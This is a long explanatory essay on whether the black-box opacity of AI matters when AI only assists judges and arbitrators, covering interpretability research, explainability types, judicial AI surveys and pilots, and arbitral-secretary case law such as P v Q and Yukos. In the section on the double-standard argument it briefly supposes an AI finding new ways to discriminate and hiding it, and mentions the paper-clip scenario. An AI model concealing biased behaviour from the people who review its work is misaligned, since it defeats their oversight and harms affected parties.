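# Does the black-box problem matter when AI only assists a human decision-maker?

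## What is the black-box problem, and what counts as AI support?

The black-box problem is the inability of users, and often of developers, to say why an AI model produced a particular output. It is most acute with large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and many of the research and drafting tools that lawyers and judges now use. Critics often cite it as a reason to keep AI away from decisions about people's rights, since someone who loses a case or is refused a loan should be able to find out why. In most legal work, though, AI provides only decision support, which means that the software finds, summarises, drafts or recommends, and a human decides and answers for the result. Some lawyers and philosophers think that opacity matters little in that arrangement. Whether they are right depends partly on what is opaque and partly on how much of the decision has already been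 made when the human sees the output.

### Why nobody can trace an output

A language model splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer transforms them using weights, which are numbers that an automatic training process adjusted repeatedly until the model predicted text well. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

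An engineer who has the model's files can inspect every step of this, but a full printout for one paragraph would contain trillions of numbers, none of them labelled "limitation period" or "credibility of the witness". Nobody chose the weights by hand, so no designer can say what a given weight is for. Looking at single units of the network does not help much either. As the newsletter essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains, most units stand for dozens of unrelated concepts because a model has to handle far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

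*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by lawyers at Debevoise, points out that a reviewer with enough time can follow a conventional program branch by branch from input to output. It attributes the contrast with language models partly to chance, since a language model will often give different answers to the same question. But chance is probably the smaller part of the difference. An operator can remove most of the variation by setting the model to pick the most probable token every time, and will still not know why that token was the most probable.

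Researchers have made some progress in tracing how models produce their outputs. *Circuit Tracing* describes replacing parts of an 18-layer language model with more readable components trained to imitate the originals, then graphing the steps that led to an output. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded in March 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it revealed might be artefacts of the tools. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Court files run to hundreds of pages, so the method would have to handle thousands of times as much text to cover one.

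Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this problem. Debevoise's lawyers think the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". That may be too strong, because a stated reason can happen to match the real cause, but the user has no way of telling when it does. The answer is more predicted text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the first output.

People also use "black box" for a decision rule that its owner keeps secret. *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones* distinguishes this from a rule that no human can interpret. A court that buys a commercial tool may face both problems. It can negotiate for the vendor to disclose a secret rule, but no contract term will make the model's weights interpretable.

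### Five kinds of explainability

When people ask for an "explainable" AI they may want quite different things. Debevoise's lawyers distinguish five. Suppose that a judge's AI tool writes a memo on whether a claimant sued too late:

- Process explainability covers who did what: the prompt, the documents that staff uploaded, the edits that a human made afterwards.
- Design explainability covers the model's purpose, training and main features.
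- Data explainability covers the data behind the model and its output, where they came from and why they suit the task.
- Model explainability covers the mechanisms or factors inside the model that caused this particular memo.
- Rationale explainability covers the factors that weighed most heavily in the result.

Ordinary record-keeping covers process, and the vendor's documentation covers much of the design. Data explainability is only partial, because the judge knows which filings went in but not which training texts shaped the answer. Debevoise's lawyers ran into the same limits with the cover picture for their article. They could document the 20 minutes of prompting and explain why they had picked that model, but they could not explain why it produced a particular font. This lack of model explainability is the black-box problem in the strict sense.

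The law often requires less than that. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a mortgage must tell the applicant the specific reasons, such as a low credit score and too much existing debt. The applicant can then correct an error, appeal, or strengthen a future application. The lender does not have to list every factor and its weight, and Debevoise's lawyers doubt that a human loan officer could.

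Rationale explainability is the ambiguous item on the list, because "the main driver of the decision" can mean either the factor that caused the outcome or the consideration that best supports it. These can differ for a language model, but they are the same for a simple scoring formula, where an applicant's debt both lowers the score and is a good reason to refuse the loan.

### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

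Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) divide the problem differently in *The black box problem revisited*, arguing that the phrase "black-box problem" lumps together four separate complaints.

The black-box problem covers four complaints. The first is opacity. In one imagined case, a program recommends sentences for repeat offenders using a database too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its designers know that it searches for patterns, but not which pattern produced a particular offender's sentence. The second is strangeness. People make sense of one another's choices by attributing beliefs, wishes and intentions, and they cannot comfortably do that with software. The third is unpredictability, meaning that the program's answers are surprising. Nobody would mind an impenetrable program that always added two numbers correctly, but surprising answers are the reason to use a program that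 finds patterns. The fourth is a lack of justification. Lawyers expect a decision to rest on reasons, and a process that nobody can retrace seems unable to supply any.

Brożek and colleagues regard strangeness and unpredictability as real and lasting problems. They dismiss the opacity complaint, largely because human minds are opaque too. They also dismiss the justification complaint, provided that a decision is justified by someone being able to defend it afterwards with good legal arguments, however it was reached. The complaint still holds if the route to a decision is part of what justifies it, a view they associate with Kant. They sketch a machine with two parts. One learns from past cases and proposes a result. The other looks for legal grounds for the proposal, which is rejected or revised if it finds none. In decision support, a person does the second part's job.

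A model explanation describes what inside the model caused an output, while a justification gives the reasons of fact and law that support a decision, whatever caused someone to reach it. Suppose the memo concludes that the claimant sued too late. A model explanation would trace how the words of the file, passing through the weights, made "too late" more probable than "in time". The justification is that the statute allows six years, the breach happened in March 2017 and the claimant filed in May 2024. A judge can check this against the statute and the file without knowing anything about the model. Even a complete model explanation would not establish whether the claim was late. But it might well show whether the model failed to take account of a letter in which the parties agreed to suspend the time limit, an omission the judge would not find by checking the stated reasons.

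### Why opacity counts against an AI that decides alone

Arbitration, in which a private tribunal settles a dispute between the parties to a contract, shows the difficulty clearly. Article 31(2) of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, requires the tribunal's award to "state the reasons upon which it is based", unless the parties agree that no reasons are needed or the award merely records a settlement. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* cites this article alongside similar duties in UNCITRAL's own arbitration rules, England's Arbitration Act 1996 and the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Courts have a comparable duty. Brożek and colleagues describe a general rule of procedure that a decision must state the facts and legal provisions behind it, and that a judgment must also address the parties' arguments.

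Reasons help the losing party understand and accept an award, guard against arbitrary awards, and can give that party grounds to have the award set aside or to resist its enforcement. A language model can easily write text that looks like reasons, but if no human took part, nobody has tested that text against the evidence or adopted it as their own, and nobody can vouch that the award is in any sense "based" on it.

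High accuracy would not obviously solve this problem. The Wolters Kluwer post describes a hypothetical AI arbitrator that is always right in easy cases and sides with the majority in hard ones. If six of eleven human arbitrators would find for the buyer, the AI would too. The losing seller would learn which side most arbitrators favour, but not what was wrong with the seller's argument. Some parties might accept that to save time and money, and the post suggests using the exception for agreed awards without reasons in small, simple disputes. So in arbitration the duty to give reasons is a strong default that the parties can waive, and opacity is a serious but not decisive objection to an AI arbitrator.

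When a human makes the decision, the duty falls on them, and they can meet it by justifying the decision. The rules quoted above do not also require an explanation of the model. This answers the formal objection but leaves open how much of the thinking the human did.

### The ladder of support tasks

The answer varies with the task. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report, interviewed judges who use AI at several levels. Arranged by how far the output reaches into the decision, the tasks form a rough ladder:

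1. Finding sources. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks an AI tool for the controlling California authorities on a subject.
2. Summarising. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads the filings before a hearing and gets back a timeline that would cost a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour.
3. Drafting from a decision already made. Rodriguez sometimes reaches a judgment first and then has AI draft the ruling, in areas of law that the judge knows well.
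4. Proposing reasons. Rodriguez asks for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, asks whether the law supports what the parties have pleaded.
5. Recommending an outcome. The tool drafts a ruling that grants or denies a request before the judge has formed a view.

Drafting ranks below proposing reasons, even though a draft may be much longer, because the judge has already chosen the result. The boundaries between rungs are also unclear. Rodriguez described uploading all the evidence in a hypothetical age discrimination case and asking for any statements that appear discriminatory. That is a search, but the tool has to classify statements by whether they appear discriminatory, which is close to the question the court has to answer.

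People have long done this work for judges and arbitrators. A tribunal secretary, often a junior lawyer, helps arbitrators with administration, research and sometimes drafting, but has no power to decide. Most of that work belongs on the lower three rungs, and people disagree about how much higher a secretary may go. Junior lawyers and law clerks routinely go higher, since a research memo often argues for a result.

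Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A judge who ignored every AI output would avoid automation bias but still fall short of appropriate reliance, because the judge would also reject correct outputs.

### How far judges have gone

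The best figures on judges' use come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a random sample of 502 US federal judges, out of 1,738, and surveyed them in December 2025; 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The judges' own uses cluster near the bottom of the ladder:

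| Use of AI | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure amounts to two judges, and the survey did not establish what they meant by it. The survey has other weaknesses. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. Fifteen respondents said they did not use AI in their work, though a few questions earlier they had reported using some of the listed tools. Several did not know whether their own staff used AI, which matters if the safeguard is supposed to be the judge's review. One judge recounted how a law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 did not exist. The clerk had already done the research by hand, but most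 people use such a tool to avoid that work.

Use among lawyers may be heavier. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* reported in November 2026 that AI had helped with an estimated 34% of the complaints that attorneys filed in Santa Clara County, California, this year, though AI-text detectors disagree widely. Some judges have begun to state publicly the limits of their own AI use. Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, issued an order in August 2026 that describes AI as a "productivity tool" for tasks such as summarising and editing, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. The order also states that judicial decisions are "never delegated to AI".

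California courts are testing a more ambitious tool. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, gave about six civil judges access to Learned Hand, which was built for the judiciary on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft tentative rulings in a style learned from samples of the judge's writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. CalMatters reported that court attorneys in Riverside County are using the tool under a $10,000 agreement, mainly to draft research memos for judges. The legal software firm Clio has since announced its purchase of the company behind Learned Hand, at the end of September, according to Law360's *Legal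 AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*.

A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the Los Angeles trial used motions that judges had already decided, and that the court was months or years from adopting such a tool. The contract, however, allows tests on live cases and refers to possible use in criminal matters, including motions to suppress evidence. Both counties' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the trials.

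The court also describes the tool as a lower level of support than its functions indicate. In Learned Hand's announcement, David Slayton, the court's executive officer, limited any use of AI to "administrative or research support". But a tentative ruling written before the judge has taken a position is a recommended outcome. Judges in the pilot must review and edit each draft before they adopt it, and the tool links its statements to their sources so that judges can check them. One Los Angeles judge outside the pilot doubted that review would be enough, telling the Los Angeles Times that even a judge who rejects the draft has already taken it as a "reference point" for any later thinking.

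## Why might opacity matter less when a human decides?

The Los Angeles judge's worry about reference points concerns how people behave. The case for tolerating opaque tools rests mainly on something else, a view about what makes a legal decision justified. Both come into the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The AI output is only an input. It has no legal effect until a human adopts it.
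2. The human can check the output against the record and the law without knowing how the model produced it.
3. If the human then decides for reasons of their own, those reasons justify the decision.
4. The human answers for the decision, to the parties and to any court that reviews it.
5. So nobody needs to know what caused the output.

The claim that a person's own reasons justify the decision is about what counts as a justification, so no experiment could refute it. Someone who rejects it has to argue for a different view of what a tribunal owes the parties.

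The other premises combine rules with predictions about behaviour, and the predictions need evidence. Where the rules reserve the decision to a person, the output is legally "only an input", but that person may not treat it that way. Anyone can in principle check a statement about a statute against the text, but a busy arbitrator may not do so. The human is also responsible for the result, but that rule is a safeguard only if it makes people more careful.

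"Can check" is also too weak a condition for the argument as written. An arbitrator who could have checked a memo but didn't has only the memo's reasons. The conclusion follows only if the human does check, and does so well enough to catch the errors that matter.

### A claim that may be too late

Take the memo about the late claim again, and put it in front of an arbitrator in a contract dispute under English law. Its conclusion that the limitation period (the time within which a claimant must start proceedings) has expired depends on five things, and the arbitrator has to verify all of them:

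| Step in the memo | What to check | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English law sets the time limit | The contract's choice-of-law clause | The clause points to another country's law |
| The period is six years | The statute and the form of the contract | The contract is a deed, which gives the claimant twelve years |
| Time began to run in March 2017 | The evidence about the breach | The claim is really about a later breach |
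| The claimant filed in May 2024 | The notice that started the arbitration | May 2024 is the date of a later, fuller pleading |
| Nothing stopped or extended the period | The whole correspondence and both sides' submissions | The parties agreed to suspend time, or the respondent hid the breach |

None of the five checks involves the model. On the memo's facts, the period ended in March 2023. If the claimant served the notice of arbitration in February 2023, the claim is in time and the memo is wrong. An arbitrator who opens the notice will see this in about a minute.

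Now suppose that the arbitrator does all five and the memo holds up. Would a model explanation add anything? It might turn out that the model reached "too late" by matching the file to a similar dispute in its training data, and that the dates played no part. This would be alarming news about the tool, but the claim would be exactly as late as before. Whether it is late depends on the law, the dates and the absence of anything that extended the period, and the arbitrator has already established those. Philosophers of science call this screening off. If F stands for the facts that settle the question and M for any facts about the model's internals, then

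P(late | F and M) = P(late | F).

In words, once the arbitrator knows F, learning M should not change their confidence that the claim is late.

The equation holds only if F is complete, and F is most likely to be incomplete in the last row of the table. The arbitrator can't open a single document to confirm that nothing extended the period. If the parties agreed in January 2022 to suspend the period for 18 months, it ran until September 2024 and the claim is in time. An arbitrator who leaves the search of several thousand emails to the tool is relying on it to establish a fact, so how it searches matters again.

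Adversarial procedure is an easier remedy than making the model transparent. The claimant has every reason to find the letter that suspended the time limit, and will produce it if given the chance to answer the point. The claimant gets that chance when the respondent has raised the time limit as a defence or the arbitrator invites both sides to comment, but not when the arbitrator bases the award on a new point from the memo without telling the parties.

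So the argument succeeds in the example, provided the check is complete. Its defenders give three more reasons to think opacity is tolerable, but each is open to a serious objection.

### Do people know why they decide?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. The Wolters Kluwer post on AI arbitrators describes an old suspicion among legal sceptics that judges and arbitrators often choose the outcome first and write the justification afterwards, so their stated reasons may not be the real ones. The post also suggests that an AI arbitrator might be less of a black box than a human mind.

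Debevoise's lawyers give everyday examples of decisions that people can't fully explain. A loan officer who turns down an application may not know how far her general view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side business would keep earning. When a law firm makes an offer to a student, each interviewer may give a different account of why, and nobody could say how much the student's grades, proficiency in Arabic or body language counted. The firm can still give its main reasons, and people generally accept those as enough.

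Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard, because they demand a kind of explanation that no human provides. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, a good explanation is that she is saving for a house. Nobody asks for the state of her neurons, which would be useless to anyone who wanted to understand her choice. They think explanations of machine decisions should likewise give the main factors and how they were weighed.

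Much of their evidence is about courts. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, even though that view rests largely on impressions. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search through weak precedents until one supports it. In a review of the psychological literature that they cite, prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors. However, they allow for stricter standards if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

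Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they already understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). This overconfidence may explain part of the double standard.

The best reply to the double-standard argument accepts that humans are opaque. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill disputes only the second. Hill argues that the hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, while those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the training data and the designers' goals. An AI could, for example, turn the universe into paper clips, which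 no human would choose to do. A more ordinary risk is that an AI may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas human racism is at least predictable. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for certain kinds of situation.

Hill's point about unfamiliar processes also applies to legal work, although a memo can't cause the kind of catastrophe described in the paper-clip scenario. Courts have had centuries to learn how people go wrong, and rules on bias, appeals and cross-examination reflect that experience. Few judges would have predicted that a research tool would invent cases. Anyone who looks up the cases can easily catch that error, so the greater concern is unfamiliar errors that the usual checks would miss.

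Another problem arises when a machine only assists the judge, and it is easy to overlook because the debate mostly compares machines that decide with people who decide. If judges can compose good reasons for a hunch, they can also compose good reasons for a machine's recommendation. Sound reasons would still justify the decision, but they would not be much evidence that the judge would have reached the same result alone, or even thought about it. The opacity of human minds therefore supports the view that law can function without knowing the causes of decisions, but it also weakens the assurance that the judge's reasons are the judge's own.

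### Can a track record replace an explanation?

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. People with good eyesight can justifiably believe that a bus is coming without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI. On their account, a physician can justifiably trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends, even though nobody can trace how the system arrived at it.

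Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. Suppose an engineer wants to understand algorithm A and builds a second program, P, that displays the factors behind A's outputs as a heat map or a decision tree. The engineer then needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, because nobody can fully survey P either, and it may leave out factors that matter. A third program to explain P would raise the same problem. Trust therefore has to come from outside the algorithm, and Durán and Jongsma look for it in evidence of reliability. Durán later presented this in *Beyond Transparency* as an "externalist" theory, meaning that something outside the believer's grasp can justify a belief.

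Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that reliability requires sound methods and consistency with expert knowledge of the subject, as well as good test scores. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would still be unreliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality.

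Buijsman's survey also covers Alex London, who pointed out in 2019 that medicine often uses treatments without a theory of why they work. London argued that if hospitals preferred explainable tools to more accurate ones, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have unnecessary tests. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that such a preference is a "lethal prejudice".

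Krishnan (2020) challenged three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is that users need a justification for believing the output, but the tool's reliability provides one. The second is that explanations expose discrimination, but anyone can look for that by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is that users who disagree with the tool need a way to reconcile the two opinions, and Krishnan thought it would be enough to know which features the tool had considered. Buijsman doubts this because people in experiments gained little from such lists.

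*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor and Wu, 2020) says that people in general already take the reliabilist view of machine learning implicitly. That is probably true of lawyers who use a search engine every day without asking how it ranks cases. But the view transfers less well from medicine to law than it first appears.

An AI's track record is harder to establish in law than in medicine. A later biopsy can show whether a cancer diagnosis was right, but a hard legal case may have no agreed answer to check a recommended outcome against. Memos on limitation periods are easier to score because most of the questions they address have a right answer.

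A system with a good record can also become unreliable when circumstances change. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that correctly treats patients from one postcode as more likely to have severe cancer, because of a toxic factory nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still overdiagnoses people who live there. A legal tool would have the same problem if a legislature shortened a limitation period. Doctors used aspirin for many years before they understood how it worked, but Véliz and colleagues note that its mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they take in new information.

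The more basic problem is that a tool's reliability can justify believing its output, but a tribunal also has to justify its decision. If a tool is right about time limits 97% of the time, the arbitrator has good reason to believe its memo. But an award that rejected the claim "because a tool that is usually right considers it late" would give the claimant no reasoning to contest. Durán and Jongsma accept a version of this, holding that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician in acting, and that someone still has to deliberate about what to do. Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation can hide value judgments, such as how much pain is worth a longer life. A tool's selection of the "key" evidence in a dispute likewise depends on judgments about what matters.

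Buijsman's main objection would apply even if results were all that mattered. The accuracy that counts is that of the human and the tool together, and nobody can read it off the tool's own score. Suppose that the tool is right with probability a. The human keeps a correct output with probability k and corrects a wrong one with probability c. If overruling a correct output always leads to a wrong answer, then

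accuracy of the pair = (a × k) + ((1 − a) × c).

In an invented example, a tool is right 90% of the time and an arbitrator working alone would be right 80% of the time. If the arbitrator overrules a fifth of the tool's correct memos and fixes half of the wrong ones, the pair's accuracy is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 77%, which is worse than either alone. If the arbitrator approves everything, the pair scores 90%, but the human review has contributed nothing. Buijsman cites experiments in which people relied too little on accurate tools and others in which they relied too much.

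This argument is a strong objection to treating a vendor's accuracy figure as decisive, but a weaker case for model explanations. It directly supports measuring how well people decide with the tool, and it supports explanations only if they improve those decisions. Buijsman expects good explanations to do so because they make an output easier to check, but concedes that an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque tool if it still leads to better decisions overall.

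### Does it matter what caused the reasons?

The third support is specific to law. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that what matters in a legal explanation is the quality of the justifying reasons "and only that". They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), who argued that the relevant reasons in administrative law are motivating reasons, meaning considerations that favour a decision and that the official actually took into account. Officials can say what moved them, and others can scrutinise the answer. An AI has no motives to report, so on Sarid and Ben-Zvi's view it can't give reasons of this kind.

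Slosser and Olsen argue that a decision's legal justification does not depend on the decision-maker's motives, which are hidden in the mind and may be unrelated to it. The law requires an explanation of the decision, not of the person who made it. An official who refuses a permit speaks for an institution, and if someone asks for reasons, the official has to reconstruct the institution's grounds, whatever their private feelings. Slosser and Olsen add that people tend to invent flattering accounts of their own behaviour, which is one of the main reasons legal systems came to require reviewable decisions.

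Most ordinary review doesn't depend on what went on in the decision-maker's mind. A court can decide whether an arbitrator applied the correct limitation period without knowing what the arbitrator was feeling. But some causes of a decision do matter legally. An award by a bribed arbitrator is vulnerable however well it reads, and an employer who dismisses someone because of their race has broken the law even if the personnel file contains a respectable reason.

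When a tool only supports the decision, the parties can at least question the human's motives. But the tool could still introduce an improper influence. For example, a model might tend to summarise the evidence of witnesses with poor English as vague or inconsistent. Each award that draws on it might give sound reasons, while across several hundred cases parties who rely on such witnesses lose more often than they should. Nobody could see this from a single award. A full explanation of the model might reveal it, but so might a comparison of outcomes across groups, as Krishnan suggested for discrimination generally. Courts could make that comparison today if they kept the data.

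Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems sometimes violates this duty. In arbitration, the duty would plausibly require somebody to weigh the losing party's case. An arbitrator who reads only the tool's summary of a 60-page submission may fall short of that, even if the award is correct and well argued. The main fault is the arbitrator's inattention, but opacity makes it worse because the arbitrator can't tell what the summary left out or why.

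### What the losing party needs

The most direct challenge comes from philosophers who think people have a right to an explanation. Buijsman describes Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defence of this right, which rests on a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that apply to them in order to plan, and they need to know how a decision was made in order to get mistakes or unfairness corrected. Others appeal to autonomy or democratic legitimacy. On these views, people's ability to influence what happens to them matters even if the outcomes would have been just as good without their involvement.

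Reliability can't satisfy this demand. Someone may accept every fact used in a decision and still think the reasoning is wrong, and Buijsman points out that they can't argue against reasoning they haven't seen. Publishing a tool's purpose, error rates and known biases would help people protest against its use in general, but it wouldn't help them challenge a particular decision.

To contest a decision, the losing party needs the human's justification. For example, the award against the claimant who lost on the time limit gives the statute, the date of the breach and the date of filing, so the claimant can reply that the notice of arbitration went out in February 2023. An account of the model's internal calculations wouldn't have helped with that reply, and it is hard to imagine a court setting aside an award because a model gave the wrong weight to a word. Buijsman reaches a similar conclusion,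 holding that the decision has to be explicable and that an opaque tool may support it in a suitable role.

That answer depends on the stated reasons being open to correction. If the arbitrator adopted the memo and wrote the reasons afterwards, a claimant who refutes one may be given another. Human hunches create the same problem, which is partly why appeals go to someone else. But a party can at least suspect a hunch, while they may not know that a tool chose which documents the arbitrator read. They would then have no reason to ask what it missed, and disclosure rules like those of the two California courts wouldn't require anyone to tell the party about the tool.

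Opacity also makes a system's errors harder to correct. When a Tesla slowed down because its software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Buijsman expects many errors to be subtler, and harder to fix without some idea of why they happen. An arbitrator who catches the wrong filing date in a memo protects one claimant, but other arbitrators will keep getting memos with the same mistake until whoever maintains the tool finds the cause.

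## Is AI really like a tribunal secretary or a junior lawyer?

Arbitrators have long worked from memos and drafts written by others, and they can't see into a junior lawyer's mind any better than into a model. If the law accepts that, it seems odd to object when software does the same job. Stefer and Fricke (2025), in *From algorithms to awards*, make this a legal argument. It is probably the most useful one in practice for tolerating opaque tools in arbitration, because it needs no new rule.

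Stefer and Fricke start from the rule that arbitrators may not hand their decision to anyone else, including an algorithm, because the parties chose them to make it. But arbitrators commonly ask junior lawyers to research the law, evaluate the parties' legal arguments and even draft parts of the award. Most lawyers accept this as long as the arbitrators make the final substantive decision. Stefer and Fricke would let AI do the same work, provided the arbitrators check what it produces, change it where necessary and decide for themselves. An arbitrator could not, for example, paste an AI summary into the award without assessing it.

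Under the paper's practical guidance, arbitrators may use AI for legal research, document review and a first draft of the award without the parties' express agreement. They need agreement before using AI to evaluate evidence or assist with legal decision-making. They may not let AI decide the issues or draft legal reasoning that no human reviews.

Stefer and Fricke also add a condition that no junior lawyer could meet. They think AI is "not adequate" for legal decision-making if humans can't trace its operations, because a tribunal can check the work only if the logic is transparent. Taken literally, this would exclude every current language model from the role the analogy was meant to justify. Their list of forbidden uses suggests a milder reading, since it rules out AI-drafted reasoning when the tool gives so little reasoning that nobody can review it. That requires a justification, which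 a language model can usually offer, rather than an explanation of how the model works. The article doesn't separate the two, and the analogy works only on the milder reading.

### What may a human secretary do?

The analogy also assumes that lawyers agree about the human case, and they don't. A 2012 survey of arbitration practitioners found that 95% supported the use of secretaries, but far fewer agreed on any particular task:

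| Task for the secretary | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 68.8% |
| Drafting procedural orders | 60.2% |
| Drafting parts of the award | 45.2% |
| Analysing the parties' submissions | 38.7% |

In a second survey a year later, only 16.5% of respondents wanted secretaries to take part in the tribunal's deliberations. Respondents were more comfortable with a secretary who drafts than with one who analyses, which fits the order of the ladder of support tasks.

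These figures appear in *P v Q & Ors* (Popplewell, 2017), the leading English decision on the subject. The dispute began when the chairman of a three-member tribunal tried to forward a letter from one party to the tribunal's secretary, with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but sent it to a paralegal at that party's law firm. The party concluded that the chairman was asking the secretary what to think, and eventually asked the court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had delegated their role.

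Its other evidence was the time that each person had spent on three procedural decisions:

| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | Other two arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with another arbitration | 9 hours | 8.6 hours | 1.5 and 3 hours |
| Refusing to pause the case | 14 hours | 10 hours | 2 and 4.75 hours |
| Producing documents | 33 hours | 45 hours | 10 and 13.5 hours |

Popplewell dismissed the application. He believed the chairman's explanation that the email was only a request for a status update. The two other arbitrators said they had read the submissions and reviewed the drafts. Nobody challenged their honesty, and the hours they had spent looked sufficient for fairly simple procedural questions.

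A secretary's help must not impair each arbitrator's personal duty to decide. Arbitrators must exercise independent judgment, taking account of both sides' submissions, and use reasonable diligence in doing so. They may hear a secretary's opinion on the merits and still meet that standard, much as judges do with law clerks. Popplewell nevertheless advised that the safest course is to give the secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the substance, since such a view may influence the tribunal, especially if its members have never been judges. But a tribunal that ignores this advice doesn't automatically fail in its duty.

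Ilhão Moreira and Zhang (2025), in *ChatGPT as a fourth arbitrator*, would be much stricter with AI. They would keep language models away from the analysis of crucial evidence and pivotal legal issues, even if both parties consented. Models could help with tasks that merely shape how the tribunal sees the case if the parties know and agree, and arbitrators could freely use them for copyediting. This would give AI less room than English law gives a secretary, so the stricter rule needs a reason specific to AI. They argue that deciding a hard case takes wisdom and a commitment to justice, that a machine-made award might be invalid, and that nobody knows who would be liable for it. These are good objections to letting a model decide, but they don't show that an arbitrator who reads the evidence should be barred from also reading a model's analysis of it.

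### Who wrote the Yukos awards?

*P v Q* concerned procedural rulings. The Yukos dispute raised the same question about the largest sums ever awarded in an arbitration. In July 2014 a tribunal sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to three former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for expropriating their investment. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, partly on the ground that the tribunal's assistant, a lawyer named Valasek, had acted as an unappointed fourth arbitrator.

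Russia relied first on the bills. Valasek worked 3,006 hours, only 381 of them before the end of the hearings on jurisdiction, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* (2015). Valasek charged the remaining 2,625 hours in the later phase, when the arbitrators charged an average of 1,661 each. Two other secretaries had already handled the administration, so Russia argued that Valasek must have been doing the arbitrators' work. The tribunal refused to break the hours down by task, saying its deliberations were confidential.

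Russia then hired two linguists to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. *The Fourth Man* (2017) reports that one of them, Carole Chaski, was more than 95% certain that Valasek had written about 70% of the three most important chapters. Puertas and Álvarez report in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries* that the other, Daelemans, put the share at 41% or more. The chapters covered Russia's preliminary objections, its liability and the amount of damages, which made up most of what the tribunal had to decide.

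A district court annulled the awards in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction, an unrelated issue. The Hague Court of Appeal (2020) reinstated them and discussed the assistant's role at length. It was willing to assume that Valasek had written substantial parts. As Puertas and Álvarez explain, the court thought that linguists could identify who wrote a text but not whether that person wrote it on their own authority or under the arbitrators' instructions. The court also rejected Russia's suggestion that an assistant might be allowed to write memos but not the decisive parts of an award. In either case, what matters is that the arbitrators check the text "for correctness and completeness" and take responsibility for it. Russia had not argued that the arbitrators had accepted the drafts indiscriminately.

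The tribunal had not fully told the parties what its assistant would do, but the court did not think this serious enough to annul the awards. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed Russia's complaint about the assistant with only abbreviated reasons. It sent the case back on another point, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2024) left the awards standing. The shareholders were still trying to enforce them in England in March 2026 (*Hulley v Russia*, 2026).

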